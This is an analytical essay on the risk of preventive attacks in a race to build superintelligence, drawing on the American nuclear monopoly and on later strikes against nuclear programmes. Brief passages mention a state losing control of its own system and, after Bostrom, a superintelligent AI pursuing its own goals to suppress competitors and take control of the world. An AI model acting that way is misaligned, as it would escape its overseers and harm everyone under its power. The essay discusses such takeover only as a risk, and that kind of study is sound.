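Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect the danger to come from states that are behind in the race. They argue against people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence before China does. These people must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions without defending them and ask what a nuclear-armed rival would then do.

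An advantage could be decisive against China or Russia only if it undermined their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Either country would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the Americans finished. A full nuclear response to such an attack would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that neither side would want a full nuclear war, so the attacker might bet on keeping the fighting limited to cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear attack might be more tempting because it would seem less likely to provoke all-out retaliation.

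They allow three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of provoking a war.

The first is that its rivals have not realised what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman reply that in this case the United States would have no reason to race, since the point was to beat a rival that was also racing. This reply applies to a government that races out of fear, but less well to companies that race for profit, which would continue even if no foreign government had realised what superintelligence would mean.

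The United States might also use secrecy to mislead its rivals about how far it had got. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to succeed, because a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. They are probably right that a project of this size would be hard to hide. Hiding how close it was to success might be easier, and a rival would need that information to time an attack.

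The remaining condition is that China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself, which would give it less reason to risk a war. Katzke and Futerman object that such a race would be dangerously close, leaving no margin for safety work. That is a good reason not to race, but it does not make an attack more likely. American companies are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so this condition may be the closest to being met.

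The list omits a follower that is thoroughly frightened but concludes that an attack would fail or do it too much harm. Those judgments concern s and k, two of the four variables in the RAND framework. Katzke and Futerman's case for a limited war shows that k might be low, but not that a rational government would count on it. That government would also have to believe that a limited attack could remove the American lead.

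The disagreement with Burdette and Demelash is therefore smaller than it looks. Katzke and Futerman describe what follows if everyone believes that superintelligence would be decisive. Burdette and Demelash also think attacks are most likely when leaders believe this, but they were judging the overall probability of war, and governments may never believe it or may believe it too late. Katzke and Futerman also do not compare a follower's attack to stop a monopoly with a leader's attack to keep one. Their argument can support a high risk of attacks to stop a monopoly without showing that attacks to keep one are rarer.

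They also argue that if a rival can steal the research, it can keep pace and need not attack, but then the United States gains little by racing. If security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival may feel that force is its only option. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage. This weakens the reconstruction's assumption that a leader's AI industry would be the harder target, because it is difficult to both spread data centres out to survive missiles and gather them together to keep out spies.

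Katzke and Futerman also differ from bargaining theory on slow progress. In the bargaining example, a shift spread over ten years gave nobody a reason to fight. Katzke and Futerman think a slow shift would give the losing side time to see the result coming and intervene early, so a gradual winner would be unlikely to pull far enough ahead. Both claims can be true, because the first is about the motive to attack and the second is about the opportunity. Together, they suggest that the risk of an attack to prevent a monopoly would be greatest if the follower could see a sudden leap in power coming well in advance.

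They conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back than race, provided it believes the other will hold back too. Root's first game, by contrast, is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Besides the risk of war, they argue that a state that won might lose control of its own system. If it kept control, the few people who controlled the system could overpower the rest of their country.

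### What a leader might do instead of attacking

A leader whose AI improves itself so fast that the gap keeps widening has no need to attack its rival. If progress is gradual, the rival may catch up before the leader has turned its monopoly into better weapons, which Mueller assumes would take more than a few years. An attack to prevent the rival from catching up would then have to use the forces the leader had before the monopoly, and the rival could retaliate as it could before. AI-enabled weapons could make the difference only if they arrived quickly, while the rival was still close enough to be worth stopping.

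This is a more serious problem for the RAND ranking than the follower's higher stakes are, because it removes what may be the leader's largest advantage in many of the cases people worry about, including a lead of only a few months. The leader would still know more about the technology and might still have the easier target, so the ranking could hold, but the difference between the two attacks would be much smaller than in the table.

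A leader that did fear a rival catching up would have milder options than attacking it. It could restrict the rival's supply of advanced chips, as the United States already does to China. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces, so that the country could live with a rival that had AGI. Measures like these reduce what the leader would lose when its monopoly ended, so it would have less to gain from an attack. Followers could also steal or imitate the leader's technology instead of attacking, but that may not help a follower that expects the race to end within months.

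The leader's own public might also refuse to support an attack to preserve the monopoly. The government would have to explain why it was risking nuclear war against a country that had only tried to build what the leader already had. A follower attacking to stop the monopoly could at least say it was fighting for survival. But a frightened public can support a war of choice, and sabotage doesn't require a public decision. If China were the leader, its government would not have to face an election over the attack. Katzke and Futerman's worry about concentrated power applies even in a democracy, because the people in control of a superintelligence might no longer need anyone's consent.

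In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers the more general question of whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to suppress its competitors and take control of the world. He gives several reasons why an organisation run by people might hold back. People rarely want unlimited power, and a state would not normally stake all its territory on a one in ten chance of expanding tenfold. Some people follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefit. People may also be unsure that their advantage is decisive, and the members of a group planning a takeover have to trust one another.

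Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI acting on its own goals would have fewer of these inhibitions. A government advised by such an AI might fall somewhere in between. The advice could remove the government's doubts about whether an attack would work, and machines could replace many of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Moral rules and a dislike of large gambles would still restrain its leaders, at least as long as they made the decisions themselves.

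This restraint makes an attack to preserve the monopoly less likely than the table implies. But a follower can't rely on it, because the follower can't easily distinguish a leader that will never use its advantage from one that is waiting until it is ready.

### Attacking a monopoly that already exists

Katzke and Futerman rule out, almost by definition, a successful attack on a leader that already has superintelligence. If a follower that had failed to stop the leader in time could still deter or defeat it, the system would not have given the leader a decisive advantage.

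Their argument leaves out the time between finishing a system and benefiting from it. The leader might have a superintelligence for weeks or years before gaining new weapons, better defences or a much larger economy. During that time the follower would no longer have to guess whether the technology worked, and the balance of military power would hardly have changed.

However, waiting for proof has disadvantages. In the table, the follower's r was 0.5. Proof would raise it to 1, which would double the value of a strike if everything else stayed the same. But s would fall, because the leader could have copied the finished system to other sites, so destroying the data centre where it was trained would no longer be enough. If s fell from 0.3 to less than 0.15, the follower would have done better to attack earlier. The follower's military position would also be getting worse. Once its chance of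 winning a war had dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, half of the expected fall, the strike would be worth no more than before the proof arrived, even if s had not fallen.

The follower would have the most time to attack if AI took years to spread through the economy and the armed forces. But it would also have time to build or steal a system of its own, and stealing a finished one could end the monopoly without force. If the change took only weeks, the follower might not have time to confirm the breakthrough, agree on a response and prepare an attack.

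The leader might also be considering an attack in the same period, to keep the follower from catching up. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, warns that a state that believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". If the follower had good evidence that a disarming strike was imminent, its own attack would be pre-emptive, and even a small chance of success might look better than waiting.

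## The American nuclear monopoly and why it was not defended by force

The closest precedent for a monopoly on transformative AI is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, and it kept a large advantage until about 1955. American leaders came to see the Soviet government as their main enemy and expected it to build a bomb eventually. Several prominent people urged the United States to attack, or at least threaten to attack, before that happened.

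### How many bombs, and how much time

The official figures in the table come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*. The higher figures come from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same series. The forecasts come from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them year by year.

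| Year | Bombs, official | Bombs, NRDC | CIA forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | The same, until the test |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | |
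| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 | |

Even the official figures exaggerate what the United States could have done at first. In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them assembled. Strategic Air Command, which would have dropped them, was in poor shape too. Jacob Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) describes it as badly coordinated, which reflected poorly on its first commander, General George Kenney. The stockpile then grew very fast, reaching 3,057 by 1955 according to the NRDC's estimate.

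Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise over time but less accurate. The CIA repeated its mid-1953 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Its analysts had based their timetable for the Soviet programme on the Manhattan Project. They also believed that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore and that Western export controls would keep it short of equipment.

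The analysts had evidence that they were wrong. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only likely use for that much calcium was in making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union did not have the ore for a programme of that size, and concluded that the programme must be going badly. The American *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* also mentioned that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

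The Soviet Union was already mining usable ore in the Urals. It also had spies inside the Manhattan Project and German scientists, and it knew that a bomb could be made to work. British analysts came closer, forecasting a bomb by January 1951, but they too assumed that the Soviets were short of uranium. Steury adds that the CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

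A mistake like this can cause a leader that delays its attack to wait too long, as in Bas and Coe's model. In August 1949 the United States thought it probably had almost four more years before the Soviet Union built a bomb, so even a president willing to go to war would have seen no need to decide yet, and no one in Washington noticed that the last chance to attack was passing.

The Americans might also have failed to notice the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, a provisional network for detecting nuclear explosions was not running routinely until the spring of 1949. Aircraft picked up radioactivity from the test, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949). Stalin was probably astonished. According to *JOE-1* (2009), he did not know that the Americans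 could detect a test, and had wanted to keep this one secret so that they would not speed up their own programme.

### Calls for war, or for the threat of war

The best-known advocate of force outside government was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Russell (1945), in *The Bomb and Civilization*, hoped that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to keep the peace everywhere. In October 1947, according to the news agency N.Z.P.A., he told an audience in Amsterdam that a war fought after the Soviet Union had a store of bombs would finish western Europe. He expected Soviet troops to occupy the Continent, the Americans to bomb it, and the Soviets to bomb Britain. In a 1948 speech, summarised in the Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell*, he argued that if Soviet aggression continued, it would be morally worse to fight after the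 Soviet Union had the bomb than before, because an early victory would be quicker and kill fewer people.

Scholars still argue over whether Russell advocated preventive war. Lackey's *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* holds that he did. Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* answers that Russell wanted only to threaten war, in order to prevent one. Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* takes a position between them, arguing that Russell thought the West should fight the Soviet Union unless it agreed, under threat of war, to international control of atomic energy. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins wrote that he did not much care whether people called this a form of preventive war, provided they understood what it was.

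Perkins's version seems the most accurate because it includes what would have happened if the threat had failed. Russell apparently expected the Soviets to give in, but a government following his advice would have had to fight if they refused. His own recollections give Blitz little support. Russell denied for a time that he had ever held such a view, but when a BBC interviewer asked him about it in 1959, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

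Russell was trying to solve what bargaining theory calls a commitment problem. Neither side could trust the other's promise not to use atomic weapons, so he wanted an international authority to hold them. He wanted the United States to threaten war, while it could still do so safely, to get the Soviet Union to accept that authority.

Most lists of people who advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union include the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory. He is supposed to have said that if other people wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. The remark comes from a magazine obituary, so it is weak evidence of what he would have recommended after careful thought. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester lists him with Winston Churchill, the physicist Leo Szilard, the Manhattan Project's director Leslie Groves and several Air Force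 generals. Reviewing the book in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell reports Quester's view that few people argued for preventive war in public, and adds the American writer James Burnham, whom Quester missed.

Military officers were often more cautious in their wording than Russell. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found that they tended to redefine aggression so that an American first strike would count as defence. An official report on the bombing of Japan, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, held that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States. In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked the paragraphs proposing this for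 Truman's attention. They did not argue against the change, but told him it was a political decision for him to make.

The most open advocacy of an attack came only after the monopoly had ended. In a letter of 29 April 1950 to the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, General Kenney (1950) wrote that the only certain way to win was to take the offensive as soon as possible. He argued that this would not be a preventive war because the United States and the Soviet Union were already at war. Kenney thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 300 bombs by the middle of 1952. Later estimates put the number at about 50, so he was overestimating a programme that had been underestimated for years.

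The argument became public that August, two months into the Korean War. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Pace's *What Are We Waiting For* recounts that many members of the public agreed with him. Many of them had little idea what atomic bombs could do or how many the country had. Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, told an interviewer that if ordered to, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". According to Time's *The Five Nests*, he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. Vandenberg suspended him. Anderson's offence was partly that he had spoken in public, since Time remarked that many fighting men had said the same thing in private.

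### What the government decided

By then, officials had considered and rejected preventive war. In April 1950 they gave Truman *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of strategy that compared four courses of action: continuing current policy, withdrawing into isolation, going to war in the near future, and rapidly building up US military, political and economic strength.

NSC 68 called the claim that free countries might be unable to mobilise fully without a war "a powerful argument in the light of history". But it rejected war, first on military grounds. The United States could deliver a heavy atomic attack, but NSC 68 estimated that this would not make the Soviet government surrender or stop Soviet forces from taking over most of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow and wreck western Europe. It also argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and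 to even more people abroad, which would make it harder to create a decent international order afterwards. Victory would do little to settle the ideological conflict.

They ruled out preventive attack but allowed the United States to strike pre-emptively if a Soviet attack was demonstrably on its way or about to come.

NSC 68 recommended a military build-up to put off the dangerous position it predicted for the country by 1954. Truman signed the paper in September 1950. The military budget request was less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950, and in 1951 the figure was more than $60 billion, according to the introduction to a published edition of the paper, though the Korean War accounts for much of the increase. In his memoirs, Truman dismissed the idea that a war could stop a war: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

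President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, was less consistent. In August 1954, a year after the worried letter that Powell cites, he told reporters that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed a preventive war. That December, his government's basic security policy rejected the idea. *Containing the Atom* notes that an advisory panel also rejected it in the Gaither Report of 1957.

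Historians disagree about how close any of this came to action. Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" covers American strategy from 1949 to 1954, when officials could see their nuclear advantage shrinking. An H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his work links this interest in the military balance to his argument that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars have believed. The Bikini report, Kenney's letter and Eisenhower's doubts support him by showing that responsible people considered preventive war, but they do not show that any president came near to ordering one.

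### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs explains much of why the United States did not attack in 1946 and 1947, when it would have started a preventive war with about a dozen. It explains less by June 1950, when the country had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to carry them to Soviet targets. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, also points out that the government chose how much to spend on making bombs, so the small stockpile may have resulted from its lack of interest in attacking rather than caused it.

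But more bombs would not have solved the problem of the Soviet army. In May 1949 a military committee reported that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population against the United States. As the historian David Holloway notes, the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, Soviet troops could occupy most of western Europe. The Soviet Union could not yet bomb New York, but this threat to America's allies partly substituted for a nuclear deterrent.

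Kenney started from the same military facts and reached the opposite conclusion. He too thought that Europe would be lost in a war, very probably including Britain, but he was thinking of a war that began with a Soviet attack, which was why he wanted to attack first. He and *NSC 68* disagreed about s, the chance that a first strike would succeed, and the committee's report on the seventy cities better supports *NSC 68*.

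The belief that there was plenty of time must have mattered before the Soviet test. The Office of Net Assessment study argues that this is probably not enough of an explanation, because governments today worry a great deal about countries that may be years from a bomb. Nor can it explain why the United States did not attack after September 1949, when its position resembled that of the declining state in the bargaining models. American officials knew by then that the Soviet Union had the bomb and expected the balance to get much worse by about 1954, but the United States still had many times as many weapons.

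Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Office of Net Assessment study also considers moral aversion to starting a war the most important reason, and notes that many officials dismissed the idea without discussing it. This explanation is plausible, but Americans objected much more to striking first than to killing civilians. The United States had burned Japanese cities and was planning to drop atomic bombs on Soviet ones if war came. A serious enough provocation might therefore have removed the objection. *NSC 68* predicted that the public would probably rally behind a war once it had begun.

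Finally, nobody had a good plan for what to do after a victory. The United States would have had to occupy or police a huge, ruined country, or return to bomb it whenever it tried to build a weapon. According to Blackwell, Quester judged that a preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution. This objection would have applied however many bombs the United States had.

It is hard to say which reason mattered most, because nearly all of them favoured restraint at the same time. The military objection seems to best explain the whole period, since Europe stayed exposed even as the stockpile grew. The moral objection may explain why officials so rarely had to debate the military one at length. If Truman had wanted a preventive war, he would have asked his generals how to overcome the obstacles, and he does not seem to have done so.

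### What the monopoly achieved

The main American attempt to bargain with the nuclear monopoly was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous atomic activities everywhere and inspect for violations, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto.

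The two sides could not agree on who should go first. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Moscow suspected that the Americans might avoid giving up their arsenal at a late stage, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. By 1950 the Americans had a similar fear. *NSC 68* warned that atomic control would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which could then attack western Europe with its larger army. Each government thought that a fair-looking agreement would leave it weaker at some point, and neither could make a convincing promise not to take advantage.

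The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Soviet Union from putting pressure on the West. In June 1948 the Soviets blockaded the western sectors of Berlin by cutting the land routes to them. The United States and its allies supplied the sectors by air, and the Soviets lifted the blockade after nearly a year. Truman also sent B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Europe. According to Holloway, though, the Air Force had not modified these planes to carry atomic bombs, and Truman made no explicit nuclear threat.

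Some American officials concluded that the bombers had worked. The airlift explains the outcome more simply, since it removed the hardship that the blockade was supposed to cause. The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, but this is hard to establish because he had good reasons to avoid a war anyway. The same difficulty applies to Europe as a whole. *NSC 68* argued that American atomic superiority inhibited Soviet aggression, but the CIA's analysts had told the government throughout these years that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. If the analysts were right, there was little Soviet aggression for the bomb to deter.

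Whatever deterrent value it had, the monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obey the United States. The Soviets tightened their control over eastern Europe while the monopoly lasted. One reason may be that the United States did not try very hard to coerce them. *NSC 68* stated that the country was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviets into agreements.

The monopoly's clearest effect was to make Stalin want a bomb. He acted unimpressed by American weapons in public, but according to the Office of Net Assessment study, he was very afraid of them in private and told his scientists and spies to spare no effort. He gave the programme to the security ministry, which hid it deep inside the country. Fear of the American bomb led the Soviet Union to try to end the monopoly as fast as possible, but not to make concessions.

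The belief that the West could win a nuclear war outlasted the American monopoly. Russell is often said to have changed his mind once the Soviets had the bomb, but the evidence suggests he took longer. Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* describes how the Cambridge University Labour Club voted by 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his recent statements on preventive war. The Spectator dates his change of mind to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that the Soviet Union developed between 1953 and 1955. Churchill also thought the hydrogen bomb made the real difference, and told Parliament in March 1955 that the atomic bomb, terrible as it was, had not taken war beyond human control.

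### What one case can show about AI

The American case is good evidence against the theory that states nearly always attack to keep a threatened monopoly, but much weaker evidence about whether they do so rarely or occasionally. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two theories, one that states attack 90% of the time and another that they attack 10% of the time. A single peaceful case would shift the odds to nine to one in favour of the 10% theory. If the theories were instead 30% and 10%, the same case would shift the odds to only nine to seven in favour of 10%.

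The American case is only a partial test of whether a state would use force to defend a monopoly. In the last months of its monopoly, the United States did not know it was about to end. Its restraint from 1949 to 1955 is better evidence, but by then it no longer had a monopoly, only a lead. The case also offers almost no evidence about whether rivals would attack to deny a state a monopoly. The United States built its first bombs while it and the Soviet Union were wartime allies, in laboratories that Soviet forces could not reach.

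Several features of the case would probably carry over to AI:

- The leader may put too much trust in its control of a scarce input. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, much as it once tried to keep uranium and equipment from the Soviet Union. Analysts in 1947 trusted that shortage so much that they explained away good evidence. A similar mistake about chips could cost the leader its monopoly, though it might also keep the peace by making an attack seem unnecessary.
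- The follower has an easier job than the leader did. It knows that the technology works, and can learn from whatever the leader publishes or fails to protect.
- A breakthrough takes time to become military power. The United States had only about 50 bombs three years after Hiroshima, which fits Mueller's expectation that AGI would take more than a few years to exploit.
- The follower can hurt the leader without having the new technology. The Soviet Union could threaten Europe with its army. China, with its nuclear weapons, could do far worse to the United States.
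- Winning once may not be enough, since the defeated country could try again.

Other features of the nuclear monopoly would not carry over to AI. A nuclear test is a definite event that leaves radioactive debris in the air, but AI may give rivals no such signal. The American government also owned every American bomb and could decide for itself whether to build more or trade them away, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems.

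Having the bomb did not help the United States design better bombs at an ever faster rate, so the Soviet Union could fall four years behind and still catch up. A rival facing AI that improved itself might not be able to. That rival would have more reason to attack than Stalin had, while the leader would have less reason to attack than Truman had.

The most worrying difference may be the size of the attack. In 1949 the available plan was to drop atomic bombs on seventy cities and then fight for Europe, and the military and moral objections were to that plan. A leader today could corrupt a rival's training run or cut the power to a few data centres. American restraint then is weak evidence that a government would refrain from these smaller attacks now. Governments that would never have bombed Moscow have since attacked smaller nuclear programmes in countries less able to retaliate.

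## Attacks considered and carried out against later nuclear programmes

The United States let the Soviet Union build its bomb, but governments have since planned attacks on several other nuclear programmes and carried some of them out. Earlier, during the Second World War, the Allies attacked a German programme because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

### German heavy water

German physicists were trying to build a reactor, which could have made plutonium for bombs. Their design needed heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons enough for uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The only factory producing it in quantity was at Vemork in Norway, which Germany had occupied in 1940.

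British engineers set out for the Vemork heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in November 1942, but both their gliders crashed and the Germans killed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got inside and blew up the equipment, along with about 500 kilograms of heavy water. The Germans had the plant running again within months. American bombers attacked it that November, killing about twenty civilians. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Most of those killed were Norwegian civilians.

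The Allies knew from Norwegian contacts that Germany was demanding more heavy water, but they did not know that German officials had decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. The attacks reduced Germany's supply of heavy water, which is partly why it never got a reactor to work, but there was no German bomb for them to stop. The Allies were ahead, so the attacks protected their lead, although they believed they were denying Germany a monopoly.

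In the terms of the earlier model, r (the chance that the danger was real) and s (the chance that any one attempt would succeed) were both low. But the Allies were already fighting Germany, so k did not include the risk of starting a war, and attacking still seemed worth the lives lost. A government at peace has to be much surer that the danger is real and that an attack will succeed.

### Plans that governments dropped

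In January 1963, President Kennedy's national security adviser named China's nuclear programme and Cuba as the president's two main concerns. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, describe a huge American intelligence effort to monitor the programme. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the Chinese facilities or attacking them with covert paramilitary forces, according to the National Security Archive, and his aides discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan.

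Kennedy also approached the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

The United States was far stronger than China, which had no bomb yet. But China had a huge army, had fought the Americans to a standstill in Korea ten years earlier, and was still formally a Soviet ally. An attack could have started another land war in Asia.

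Another argument against attacking was that a Chinese bomb would not change very much, a position set out in a State Department study in October 1963. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study as saying that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the United States and China. The study predicted that China would continue its existing behaviour, such as probing its neighbours' defences, fighting small border wars and supporting revolutionaries. The National Security Archive notes that the study described the bomb's direct military value to China as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory.

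In bargaining terms, the study held that the gap between p and q was small, so a preventive attack would prevent little. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the study, but the title of The Diplomat's article gives it too much credit. The main decision came eleven months later, in September 1964, when President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they preferred a Chinese nuclear test to an unprovoked attack on China. They also agreed to reconsider attacking the Chinese nuclear sites if war began for another reason.

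In late August 1964, CIA analysts had predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, because they did not think it had enough plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. The US government had misjudged the programme's progress, as it had with the Soviet programme in 1949, but this time it had already decided that the programme's progress did not justify war.

Five years later, the Soviet Union considered attacking China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the Ussuri River in March 1969. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials put similar questions to communist parties in eastern Europe. The Americans made clear that they would not approve.

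By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and probably had a few weapons that it could deliver. The Soviet Union had thousands, but it could not be sure of destroying all of China's, and its generals would have had to consider a long war against a country of some 800 million people. It did not attack, but China agreed to talks about the border soon afterwards, so the threat alone may have been useful. Historians still argue over whether Soviet leaders were preparing to strike or were spreading the story to frighten China into negotiating. If a rival made threats of this kind over AI, a government would find it just as hard to tell whether the rival meant to attack.

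The United States came closer to attacking North Korea in 1994. That spring, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs, and American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough for one or two. Defense Secretary William Perry had a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, and was confident it would work.

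This case had a high s and an unacceptable k. Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected a strike to lead to a general war. They forecast 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. In June, Bill Clinton was discussing reinforcements with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea was willing to freeze its programme. The agreement signed that October stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years. It then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

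The agreement delayed the programme for longer than most attacks on nuclear programmes have, and a strike could not have removed plutonium that the Americans had not located. Both points count against the conclusion some people draw from this episode, that Clinton should have attacked.

### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel has been much more willing to attack. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could load it with fuel. Israel had the stronger air force, and most analysts think it already had nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. Iraq was fighting a war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. The main immediate consequence for Israel was a United Nations Security Council resolution, supported by the United States, condemning the raid.

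Osirak became the standard example of a successful preventive attack. Defenders of the attack argue that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and that Osirak gave him a way to get the plutonium. Israel destroyed it, and Saddam still had no bomb when Iraq invaded Kuwait nine years later. The United States and its allies might not have dared to drive him out if he had had one.

One of the critics' two main arguments is that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb. The reactor was not well suited to making plutonium, and if Iraq had made it secretly, its suppliers would probably have cut off the reactor's fuel. On this view, Israel destroyed a reactor that would have remained under foreign observation and might never have produced a weapon.

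Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor set off a covert Iraqi weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route, and the new programme was grossly inefficient. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a preventive attack can raise the long-term risk that its target will build a bomb.

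Both sides can accept that the raid removed the reactor and that Iraq then worked harder in secret. They disagree about what would have happened without it, which depends on Saddam's intentions in 1981. Iraq had no organised weapons programme at the time, but he might still have started one. The country was oil-rich and at war with a larger neighbour, and Saddam was known for acting without restraint. But if he had started a programme at Osirak, French technicians and international inspectors would have been well placed to notice.

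The evidence favours the critics' view that the raid did not solve the problem, since Iraq came close to a bomb anyway. The programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which led to his defeat in 1991 and to inspections that found and dismantled the secret facilities. Israel could not have planned on that. The defenders can still argue that the harder technical route delayed Iraq by just enough, though nobody can test this.

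Israel's attack on Syria is a better example of success. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in the desert with North Korean help. Israel had photographs from inside the building. It had first asked President George W. Bush to attack, but he declined, partly because American analysts had found the reactor but not the rest of a weapons programme.

Israel feared that Syria would retaliate with missiles, so it did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018. This let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that nothing important had happened. Syria cleared the site and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt the reactor. Syria depended on North Korea for the technology and had few experts of its own, whereas Iraq had a larger scientific workforce and more money. An AI industry would resemble Iraq's programme much more than Syria's in this respect, because most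 of the people who know how to rebuild it would survive a raid on its buildings.

### Iran

For years the United States and Israel tried to slow Iran's programme without bombing it. Their best-known attempt was Stuxnet, a computer worm that reached the enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges separated the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. The worm changed how fast the centrifuges spun until they broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges, roughly one in nine, around the end of 2009.

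Neither government admitted responsibility, and Iran did not start a war over it. The delay may have lasted from a few months to two years. Iran went on to install many more centrifuges, so Stuxnet supports Mueller's suspicion that attacks small enough to hide also achieve less. Israel also assassinated several Iranian scientists. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment under an agreement with the United States and other powers, but President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons.

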